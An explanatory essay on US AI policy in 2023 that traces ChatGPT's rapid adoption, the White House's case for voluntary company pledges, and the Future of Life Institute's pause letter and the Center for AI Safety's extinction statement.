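# Political urgency after ChatGPT's launch and the turn to voluntary AI pledges in 2023

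## From ChatGPT's launch to the July 2023 pledges

In July 2023 seven American technology companies promised the White House that they would test, protect and label their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These public pledges were negotiated with the government, but they were voluntary and carried no legal penalty of their own. They came less than eight months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT, AI policy had mostly been a subject for specialists. By the spring of 2023 Congress was holding hearings on it, and prominent researchers and executives were signing public warnings about where the technology might lead. President Joe Biden's administration wanted to show a response within months, and the pledges were its first major one.

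### ChatGPT and the 100 million figure

ChatGPT writes replies to questions and instructions typed in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, software that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. The first version used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022, some months before the public launch. OpenAI (2022) described at the launch how it had further trained this model for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to steer the model towards replies that people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

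OpenAI presented ChatGPT modestly, as a free "research preview" to collect users' feedback. Users who sent in reports had a chance to win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. The company warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, that slightly rewording a question could change the reply, and that the program would sometimes follow harmful instructions despite its training to refuse them.

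ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. It had a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). The better-known figure of 100 million monthly users by January 2023 comes from a 1 February research note by analysts at the Swiss bank UBS. Hu (2023) reported it for Reuters the next day in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The analysts worked from outside OpenAI, using data from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic. According to those data, about 13 million different visitors a day used ChatGPT in January, more than double the December level.

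Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* cites an estimate from the same note that ChatGPT had 123 million unique visitors in January, up 116% from the month before, which implies roughly 57 million in December. The January total was level with the December audience of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was then 14 years old.

The famous figure is an outside estimate of visitors to a website, which can count the same person twice, once on a laptop and once on a phone. The comparison that made it a record is even looser. TikTok took about nine months after its global launch to reach 100 million users and Instagram took two and a half years, but Hu took those times from another firm, Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. These problems don't cast doubt on the speed of ChatGPT's growth, but "fastest-growing app in history" rests on estimates from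 two different firms, and politicians and journalists often repeated it as plain fact. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, as Rocha reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). That count may also include some people more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

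### What US policy on AI consisted of before

The federal government already had two general documents on AI. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's launch, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The 73-page document set out five principles for automated systems, including protection against algorithmic discrimination and the option of dealing with a person instead of a machine. Despite its title, it created no rights that people could enforce in court. It focused on automated decisions about people in fields such as hiring, credit and health care, and contained little about general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

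In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST had begun work on it in 2021, so it was not a reaction to ChatGPT, which launched two months before the framework appeared. The framework gives organisations a procedure for finding, measuring and managing the risks of the AI they build or use. Using it is voluntary, and an organisation can adopt only part of it.

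Existing laws still applied to AI, so agencies could use their powers against a lender whose algorithm discriminated, for example. Early in 2023 Biden also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to root out bias in their own use of AI, and the National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven new research institutes. But no federal law required the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities before release, or to tell the government that it existed.

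In *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, a June 2023 CNN report by Diamond, several White House advisers said they had worried about the administration's lack of focus on AI, but that ChatGPT had ended the problem. A member of the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, spoke of a "wake-up call" inside the government and said the same interview would have gone very differently six months earlier. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in the White House science office until the previous summer, thought ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear" by spreading specialists' existing concerns to the public.

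In early April, an aide demonstrated ChatGPT to President Biden in the Oval Office, having it summarise a Supreme Court ruling on the Delaware River and then turn it into a Bruce Springsteen song. Biden was impressed, and by the end of the meeting, which also covered cybersecurity and jobs, he had reminded his staff that AI should be a top priority. Diamond relied on insiders for this account, several of them anonymous, and an administration has reasons to present itself as alert. Still, the former official and the outside advisers described the timing much as the serving staff did.

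### Four instruments and what each needs to start

A government can try to change AI companies' behaviour with several instruments. The relevant difference between them is what must be in place before anyone can use them.

A voluntary pledge is the easiest measure to arrange because it needs only officials willing to ask and companies willing to agree. They can start drafting immediately, without a vote in Congress or an agency having to find a legal basis. But a company can refuse, or accept only the wording it likes. The July 2023 pledges contained eight commitments on safety, security and trust. For example, the companies would have their systems tested before release, in part by independent experts, and would guard their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They would also develop ways to tell users when content came from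 AI, such as a watermark. A company that broke such a promise would first face embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against firms that deceive the public, and a false public promise might qualify, but that power comes from an older statute and the pledges did not expand it.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Lawyers and the affected agencies work through the text before the president signs it. A president can tell agencies how to buy and use AI, since they work for the president, but an order can bind private firms only where a statute already allows it. Biden's early 2023 order on bias addressed the government itself. The much longer order of October 2023 also required reports from the developers of the most powerful models. For this it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets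 the president place certain demands on industry. A later president can revoke an executive order with another signature.

Rulemaking is the procedure by which a US agency uses power given to it by Congress to write rules that have the force of law. Companies that break these rules can face penalties. The agency usually publishes a proposal, takes comments from the public, answers them and publishes the final rule, a process called notice and comment. An agency can write a rule only if a statute already covers the subject, which was a serious obstacle in 2023. Many agencies had authority over particular uses of AI, in medical devices or consumer lending for instance, but Congress had given none of them the specific job of supervising frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or beyond the most capable level of their time. A president can order an agency to begin writing a rule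 but cannot give it power that Congress has not granted.

A statute can supply it. Congress can create an agency, require licences or tests and set fines, and no other instrument on this list can do all of that. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, which is why there were many AI bills in 2023. For a bill to become law, both chambers must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. Republicans held the House of Representatives that year and Democrats the Senate, so any AI law needed votes from both parties. Diamond reported that senior officials accepted that some of the new problems would require legislation, but believed they could and should begin through executive action.

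A pledge can also supply wording for a later order or statute, and an order can direct an agency to work on a rule. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet announcing the pledges, the White House said it was already developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, so it was not offering the pledges as a replacement for law.

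### The events of 2023

The main events fall within eight months:

- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT.
- **22 March:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued the pause letter, an open letter asking for a halt of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
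- **4 May:** Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **21 July:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their pledges.
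- **12 September:** Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability made the same eight commitments.
- **30 October:** Biden signed the executive order that used the Defense Production Act.

The first pledges came eleven weeks after the May meeting, and the executive order came fourteen weeks after those pledges. The administration had been preparing several measures at once. In June, officials told Diamond to expect company commitments by the following month. They also told him to expect, over the summer, executive orders and guidance from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. The commitments arrived on time. In its July fact sheet, the White House said the budget office's draft guidance was coming "soon", and it said so again when it announced the second round of pledges in September. The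 executive order arrived in the autumn, and Congress passed no general law on AI that year.

Research money and an order on bias came first after ChatGPT's launch, but the pledges were the first measure in which the government obtained specific commitments from the leading developers about how they would test and secure their most powerful models. In September the White House called them "an important bridge to government action", which fairly described its intention and acknowledged that binding measures had yet to come. The administration had the president's attention, several measures in preparation and companies asking for regulation, so it might have led with something stronger, and its decision to start with pledges needs explaining.

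## The White House's case for quick pledges

Biden's officials gave their reasons for seeking quick pledges many times between April and October 2023, in interviews, speeches and press briefings, but never set them out in one place. Jeff Zients, who became White House chief of staff in February, did much of the talking, and his office ran the AI work. His deputy for policy, Bruce Reed, oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. Arati Prabhakar directed the White House science office and advised Biden on the technology. She was an applied physicist who had led the Pentagon's advanced research agency and worked as a venture capitalist. Vice President Harris led the meeting with the chief executives in May.

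### The argument

Put together from their statements, the officials' argument at its strongest has five premises:

1. AI products change within months, while Congress and federal agencies usually take years, so a slow response would deal with products that companies had already replaced.
2. Washington had made this mistake before, with social media, and young people were living with the results.
3. Safeguards are easier to build into a product at the start than to add once companies have settled into their habits.
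4. A few American companies made the most capable models, and they could promise immediately what a law would take years to require.
5. Taking promises first would not stop the government from issuing orders and passing laws afterwards.

So the White House should collect promises first, and back them with binding measures as those became available.

"You've got to measure time in weeks," Zients told Diamond in June 2023. If the government acted too slowly, he said, the technology would already have overtaken whatever it did. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported Zients's recollection that Biden had told him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," and wanted his staff to go at least as fast as the technology. Zients said this just as Biden was about to sign the October executive order, when the White House had good reason to look energetic. Ben Buchanan,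 who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, remembered the same message in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024), a podcast, while he was still working for Biden.

According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (June 2023), the White House was working with companies on voluntary pledges partly because it feared that the regulatory process would be too slow for the AI products then emerging.

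The pace of AI gave Zients a good reason to begin with the quickest measure, but it doesn't show that this measure is strong enough to be worth having. Zients himself talked about pulling every lever the government had. A pledge about the models of 2023 can also go out of date as easily as a rule about them, though a company and a few officials can rewrite a pledge sooner.

### What officials learned from social media

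At three AI events before and during the announcement of the pledges, Biden made much the same point: social media had shown the harm that powerful technologies can do without safeguards. At the first, a meeting with his science advisers on 4 April, he mentioned mental health, self-image and hopelessness, especially among the young, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023). He repeated the point to researchers in San Francisco on 20 June, in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023), and again on 21 July with the companies in the room. Zients drew the practical conclusion that day, saying "we cannot chase this technology," according to Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023).

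The failures of social media can be blamed on the government acting too late, which favours doing something quickly, or on its relying too long on companies to police themselves, which is an argument against pledges. A reporter raised the second explanation on the evening before the May meeting, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). She asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's record. The senior official on the call did not say whether it did, but answered that the technology would demand responsible behaviour from everybody, and that the White House wanted to discuss how the companies would meet the responsibilities they had already acknowledged.

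Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, took the second view when the pledges came out. He said in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) that the past decade had taught that many companies offer "a lot of lip service". Reed later joined Steyer's group as its head of AI.

Biden's remarks give the second reading some support. In all three speeches he went straight from social media to the laws he wanted from Congress: strict limits on the personal data that companies collect, a ban on advertising targeted at children, and a requirement that companies put health and safety first. He was still asking for these laws in 2023. The history of social media is therefore good evidence for acting early, but it gives no particular reason to expect voluntary promises to work. Officials could reply that they meant to follow the promises with laws,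 but their case would then depend heavily on those laws being passed.

They could also point to a difference in the companies' attitude. Most leading AI developers were asking Washington to regulate them in 2023, as Diamond reported, although their proposals and motives varied. That made it easier to get them to negotiate, but it isn't evidence of how they would behave once keeping a promise hurt their business.

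### Why officials wanted safeguards in place early

At the April meeting, Biden said that AI systems should have protections built in from the start rather than added later. Prabhakar made a similar argument on 19 July, two days before the announcement, in Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When the moderator asked about open-source models, which developers publish for others to run and modify, she said that any system, open or closed, should be safe and effective before release.

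Her answer works best for the models she had been asked about. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people anywhere can keep copies, and no later rule will get them back. Other safeguards can wait with less damage. A company can add a watermark to a product already on sale, or publish a report about its weaknesses, though people may already have come to harm by then. Waiting could also let companies get used to competing on how quickly they release new models. A company that stopped for two months of testing would then fall behind, and each further release would make the habit harder to break. This is plausible, but officials argued it mainly by analogy with social media, which can't show whether AI companies' habits would set within months or years.

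### What the companies could promise sooner

Prabhakar gave another reason for caution about immediate rules, perhaps the most persuasive part of the case. At Aspen she said that nobody yet had the tools and methods to know when an AI model was safe and effective. When the moderator asked whether this meant that existing models were unsafe, she said that people did not know, "and that's a bad place to be". A binding safety rule needs a test that a company can run and an inspector can check, but a company can pledge to help develop such a test before one exists. The White House's pledge document, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), described model evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry.

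In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), an Associated Press interview from August, Prabhakar compared AI to medicine. She said that she took a medicine every day without being able to predict exactly how it would act on her cells. Before clinical trials, people could sell a powder that might cure or kill a customer. Trials gave society a way to know enough, and she thought AI needed something similar. The comparison supports the officials' case on timing, since somebody has to work out what a good trial is before a regulator can demand one. But the law now requires trials of new medicines, and a drug company's promise to run them would not be enough. The missing science also weakens the AI companies' promises, because it is hard to show that a company has skimped on a test if experts can't agree on what an adequate one looks like.

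Most of the relevant knowledge was inside the companies. Buchanan pointed out on the podcast that nuclear technology and space flight had developed much closer to the US government, while current AI came out of the private sector. The government therefore had to work out its relationship with the developers before it could do much else. Zients told Axios that legislation would be necessary even to build the expert staff the government lacked.

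The companies were also few. Anja Manuel, who directs the Aspen Security Forum, said during Prabhakar's session that the largest models cost $100 million or more to train, so they belonged to big companies that officials knew and could deal with. She was close to despair about the many cheaper models, and Prabhakar agreed that this was a fair description. Prabhakar told the Associated Press that it was fortunate that so many leading developers were American. A handful of signatures could be worth having because the White House could call the main developers into one room, although a pledge by seven companies does not cover a small developer who has not signed it.

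Prabhakar stressed that many of the harms people feared, including fraud with a cloned voice and computer crime, were already illegal. In April, four agencies, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, had issued a joint statement reminding companies that AI was no excuse for breaking existing law. Prabhakar found it unclear how to regulate the core technology. On this view, the pledges had a narrower purpose than critics who called them toothless supposed. They covered how developers tested and guarded their models, while prosecutors remained responsible for pursuing fraud.

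The White House was less clear about how it would hold companies to their pledges. In NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), Zients promised to use "every lever that we have in the federal government," but NPR found no exact plan for doing so. Buchanan later said more specifically that anyone could check whether the companies kept their promises, because they had made them to the public as well as to the president and published long reports on their testing when they released major models. When his interviewer objected that people don't even read their privacy settings, Buchanan agreed that they don't, but thought the testing reports had received much more attention.

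In August a reporter asked Prabhakar which commitments had been hardest to get. She avoided the question but conceded that, even with every good intention, the realities of the market limit how far an individual company can go. She called voluntary commitments "only one part of it" and said that both the executive branch and Congress had to do their share. A company that spends longer on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. If all the leading companies make the same promise, that risk is smaller, but only as long as each believes the others are keeping it.

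### From the Oval Office to the 4 May meeting

Senior officials had started meeting on AI two or three times a week earlier in the spring, Diamond reported, and the subject came up regularly at the Saturday strategy sessions of Biden's closest advisers. The discussions covered misinformation, cybersecurity, the economy and fairness. One task was to list existing regulations that the government could apply to AI and note where it needed new ones. A senior official called Zients an "accelerator" of this work. Reed and Prabhakar were in the Oval Office for the ChatGPT demonstration, which Wired placed in March rather than early April.

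Talks with companies had also begun by then. In April, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from several technology companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to discuss the cybersecurity risks of the new tools. She urged them to consider watermarking AI content, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The pledges included watermarking three months later, so at least one of their subjects was under discussion before Harris met the chief executives.

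The White House briefed reporters on 3 May and released its announcement at five the next morning, before the meeting took place. The $140 million for research institutes would bring their number to 25 and their total funding to about half a billion dollars. That summer, the Office of Management and Budget would release draft guidance for public comment on the government's own use of AI. Leading developers had agreed to let outsiders test their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Akin Gump's *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* lists these developers as Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI.

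At DEF CON, thousands of people would try to make the models misbehave, a practice called red-teaming that security specialists had long used on ordinary software. The organisers would pass any flaws to the companies to fix. The senior official on the press call described it as the first public assessment of several large language models together. A reporter asked whether it would continue as companies released new products or was a "one-shot snapshot", and the official would only call it an important first step. The test was itself a small voluntary pledge. The companies had agreed to a specific request from officials, which gave the White House something to announce before the chief executives arrived.

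The administration sent ten senior people to the meeting. Besides Harris, Zients, Reed and Prabhakar, the White House listed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, domestic policy adviser Susan Rice, economic adviser Lael Brainard, White House counsel Stuart Delery and Mike Donilon, a senior adviser to Biden. They met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. An official thought it was the first such meeting with these executives, but wanted to check. The group's seniority fits the officials' claim that AI had become a top priority. Its range of roles also shows how broadly they defined the subject, since a meeting only about product safety would hardly have needed both the national security adviser and the economic adviser.

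Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". The White House gave three topics for the discussion: how open the companies should be about their systems with policymakers and the public, how to evaluate whether systems are safe and work as intended, and how to protect them from attack. The July pledges covered all three, with public reports, testing before release and protection for model weights. The only commitment by the chief executives in the official account was to keep talking to the administration.

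Harris (2023) said in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* that the companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. She also mentioned possible new regulations and support for new legislation. She expected "follow through and follow up in the weeks to come".

### The 78 days to the announcement

According to Reed's account, published in Politico Magazine in November 2023, the White House asked the companies to come back in a month with ideas, and his office drafted the commitments. Neither Harris's statement nor the official account of the meeting contains a deadline. But Buchanan also said that the White House called in the executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments and then worked on the text with them, which suggests that officials had pledges in mind from the start.

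The dates fit a deadline of about a month. On 9 June, five weeks after the meeting, Bloomberg Law quoted Zients saying companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now".

During the drafting, the White House hosted another meeting at the companies' request, on cybersecurity threats and good practice. On 20 June Biden met researchers and advocates in San Francisco to hear views from outside the industry. Boak and O'Brien reported that he told the advocates to take as long as they needed. In July Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups, about two months after she had met the chief executives. The administration also consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments, including Japan, Britain, Kenya and Chile. This was a lot of consultation in a short time for a document of a few pages, but it was no substitute for notice and comment.

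The announcement came on Friday 21 July, 78 days after the May meeting. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had joined the four companies from May. Biden spoke for about six minutes without Harris, who was on her way to Florida. He said that the two of them had met "these leaders" two months earlier and that most of them were back, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). All four companies were back, but Axios's list of those due to attend includes only one of their chief executives from May, Amodei. Microsoft sent Brad Smith, OpenAI sent Greg Brockman and Google sent Kent Walker, all senior leaders.

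Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but said they were only a promising step and that managing the risks would take new laws, regulations and oversight. Among his staff, Zients told NPR that the pledges were "a good start, but it's just a start", and Reed told Axios that the government would have to do a lot more and that the companies recognised this. Officials also wrote this sequence into the document, which said the companies intended to keep to their commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

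Officials defended the modest result as what could be done in a month. That is reasonable for the companies' first ideas, but the whole process lasted two and a half months, and the White House set the timetable itself. No statute required an announcement in July. A better defence is that the pledges came sooner than other measures officials were preparing. The budget office's draft guidance covered only the government's own use of AI, so it needed no company's consent and no new law. Yet it had still not been released in September, by which time fifteen companies had made the pledges.

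### How participants later judged the speed

In August 2023, the Associated Press asked Prabhakar for a timetable for the next steps. She said she had none: "I will just say fast." The executive order, with its reporting requirement for developers, followed at the end of October.

Alondra Nelson led the White House science office during work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. At the end of Biden's term, she told Shivaram (2024), in *Biden's legacy on AI policy*, that government will never move as quickly as a start-up, but that on AI it had shown it could move much more quickly than before. Nelson was speaking of an administration she had served, but she had left the White House before the pledges and so was not defending her own part in them. Shivaram reported that Biden's main actions on AI came within about six months, much faster than the government's earlier responses to big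 technology companies.

Buchanan spoke again about the slowness of government after he left it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he described his work on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, but it took them until October 2022 to get the first controls in place. "Everything in government is a slog sometimes," he said. He would have liked to do "even more, even faster".

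He was not talking about the pledges, but the case helps test the officials' first premise. The controls were binding, but the White House could impose them without a new law from Congress, and they had determined supporters there. They still took well over a year, while the pledges took 78 days. The comparison isn't exact. Export controls hit the sales of some very large companies and strained relations with China, and Buchanan himself thought it fair that such a decision should have to run a gauntlet first. That is an argument for some of the delay Zients wanted to avoid, because officials who take longer have more chances to find out that they are wrong.

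The record is poorer on the fifth premise, that laws would follow the promises. Zients told Axios in July 2023 that the country needed legislation to give the government authority over the companies and "to hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". Nearly a year later, Buchanan's interviewer asked him whether companies would have to explain what material they had used to train their models. He answered that the government had no legal power to make them tell the public, and that it was ultimately up to Congress what the government could compel. In December 2024, when Biden was about to leave office, Shivaram reported that Congress was still moving at "a Washington pace".

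## What the pause letter and the extinction statement asked of governments

Biden's officials thought AI was moving too fast for ordinary government and looked for a quicker way to act. The Future of Life Institute also thought AI was outpacing government, but its pause letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop until governments had caught up. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, published ten weeks later, asked only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI become a global priority. Both organisations wanted binding rules, but only the pause letter mentioned any.

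### The six-month demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) runs about two pages before the signatures. Institute staff wrote it in consultation with several outsiders, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter's date.

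The institute argued that AI systems were starting to compete with people at general tasks, while companies raced to build models that nobody, including the companies themselves, could reliably understand or control. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and falsehoods, whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of their civilisation. The institute did not want "unelected tech leaders" to make these decisions. A reader could sign out of concern about propaganda and lost jobs, which were ordinary worries by 2023, or about losing control of civilisation, which depended on systems that nobody had built.

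The institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Existing products could stay on sale, and research to make existing models more accurate and easier to understand would continue.

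The pause letter called for voluntary action first and government compulsion second, the order the White House later chose. But it asked companies to stop work they cared about, and called for a government ban if they didn't stop soon.

To justify the timing, the institute cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "We agree," the institute replied. "That point is now." The argument was clever because it left only the date in dispute, but the letter contains little about why GPT-4 should mark the limit, beyond the general claim that models were becoming competitive with people.

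The request also lacked details a government would have needed to act on it. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute suggested defining "more powerful" by the amount of computation in a training run, but the letter gave no figure and did not name a government, a legal basis or an end date for the moratorium. In the United States, no agency was responsible for supervising frontier models, so a president who wanted to comply would first have had to find the legal authority to do so.

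The letter argued that society could pause a technology, and gave as examples human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics and research that can make viruses more dangerous. The FAQ added the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists and government experts agreed on rules for safely combining DNA from different organisms after biologists had halted some of those experiments. Asilomar is a good precedent for the voluntary pause the letter requested, but it is less applicable to companies that had investors to satisfy and would each have had to trust their competitors to stop too.

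The FAQ conceded that building the institutions the letter wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also argued that six months was too short for foreign competitors to catch up. These answers don't fit together well, because a pause long enough to build new institutions would also give competitors more time.

The safety standard was even harder to meet. If Prabhakar was right that the tools for judging a model's safety did not yet exist, six months would hardly have been enough to develop protocols that established safety beyond a reasonable doubt. The institute could reply that the lack of tools was the best reason to pause, but that would also justify a pause of several years.

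### What governments were to build during the pause

The institute wanted the pause to allow time to create new institutions. The letter called for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of powerful systems and large stocks of computing power, and watermarks to tell real content from synthetic. It also called for auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

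Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) developed most of these ideas into seven recommendations, which governments could follow whether or not the companies stopped:

- **Audits:** Accredited outsiders would have to certify powerful general-purpose models before release. The developer would need to show that it had reduced the risks, and disclose those that remained.
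- **Computing power:** Companies would have to complete a risk assessment before they could use large amounts of specialised computing power. Chip suppliers and cloud providers would check who their customers were, and software inside the chips could alert regulators to unauthorised training runs.
- **National agencies:** Each country would have an AI agency with the power to demand impact assessments and act on what they revealed.
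- **Liability:** Developers of general-purpose systems would pay for the harm these caused even if nobody could prove carelessness, and would sometimes share the bill with companies that used their models.
- **Leaks:** Developers would have to put a hidden mark in the model itself, so that they could trace stolen copies. In March somebody had leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users.
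- **Research:** At least a quarter of the resources provided through any new national AI laboratory would go to technical safety projects.
- **Disclosure:** Chatbots would have to identify themselves as machines, and governments would fund better ways of showing where content came from.

The institute focused on computing power because governments could measure it much more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because only a few companies supplied the most advanced chips.

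Most of the programme needed the force of law. A company can promise to hire an auditor or label its content, but it can't set up a regulator or make its competitors liable in court. The institute also criticised the existing American approach because NIST's voluntary framework let organisations "accept" the risks they created for society instead of dealing with them. It made this criticism in April, three months before the pledges, and later objected to voluntary promises as well. It admitted that governments might not manage everything in six months, but thought a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started.

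### Why people signed the pause letter

Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and pranksters added false names, which the institute had to remove. On 29 March Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures.

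That spring, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 of the signatories in person or remotely, and offered a questionnaire to people without time for an interview. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

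Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that anybody who signed expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons given for it were wrong, but knew that its famous names would attract attention. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Most also did not share the apocalyptic fears expressed in it and were more worried about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, job losses, and the power of a few companies.

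Signatories of the pause letter shared a belief that AI companies were moving too fast, and they hoped a public letter would make others pay attention. Some had the developers in mind. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Others wanted to reach the public or the government. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Phillip Isola, an MIT computer scientist, was pleased by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. He expected it to "probably mess it up", but thought that was better than ignoring the subject.

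None of the signatories would have left AI entirely to the free market, though they disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let others examine its data and training methods, but did not want it to stop its work. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, wanted to keep the largest models away from the general public. Vardi and Isola raised the possibility of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, who was most worried about extinction, thought nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop.

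About a quarter of the people contacted took part, and MIT was over-represented, so the interviews can't show what share of all signatories held any of these views. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledged the small sample and the selection bias. But the interviews establish that some people signed without supporting the letter's main demand. An official looking at the list of names could safely conclude that many experts were worried, but not that they would support a moratorium if the government tried to impose one.

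### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked its signatories to agree to much less. Its single 22-word sentence states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war. In a short introduction, the center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously, which requires each person who holds an opinion to know that the others hold it too.

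In an interview reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that even people in AI wrongly believed only a handful of "doomers" had such fears, when many more had expressed them in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The center kept it short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign. Hendrycks said that listing 30 possible measures would have diluted the message.

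The center first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. The sentence then reached several of the main AI companies, where some employees signed it. More than 350 people had signed by the time it was published on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem with false names.

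Roose noted that few people from the leading laboratories had signed the pause letter. The chief executives of three of them signed the extinction statement: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Inflection, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also signed. The statement therefore had a senior signatory from five of the seven companies that made pledges in July. Meta's leaders had not signed when it came out, and the press release did not mention Amazon, but both companies joined the pledges. A company evidently did not have to accept the warning about extinction to promise safety tests. Mostaque signed both texts, and Stability AI made the same pledges in September.

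The extinction statement does not estimate how likely extinction is or when it might happen, or explain how AI could cause it. It proposes no measures, sets no deadline and does not identify who should act. Bengio and Russell, who had helped with the pause letter demanding that companies stop training larger models, could sign it alongside executives whose companies were training such models.

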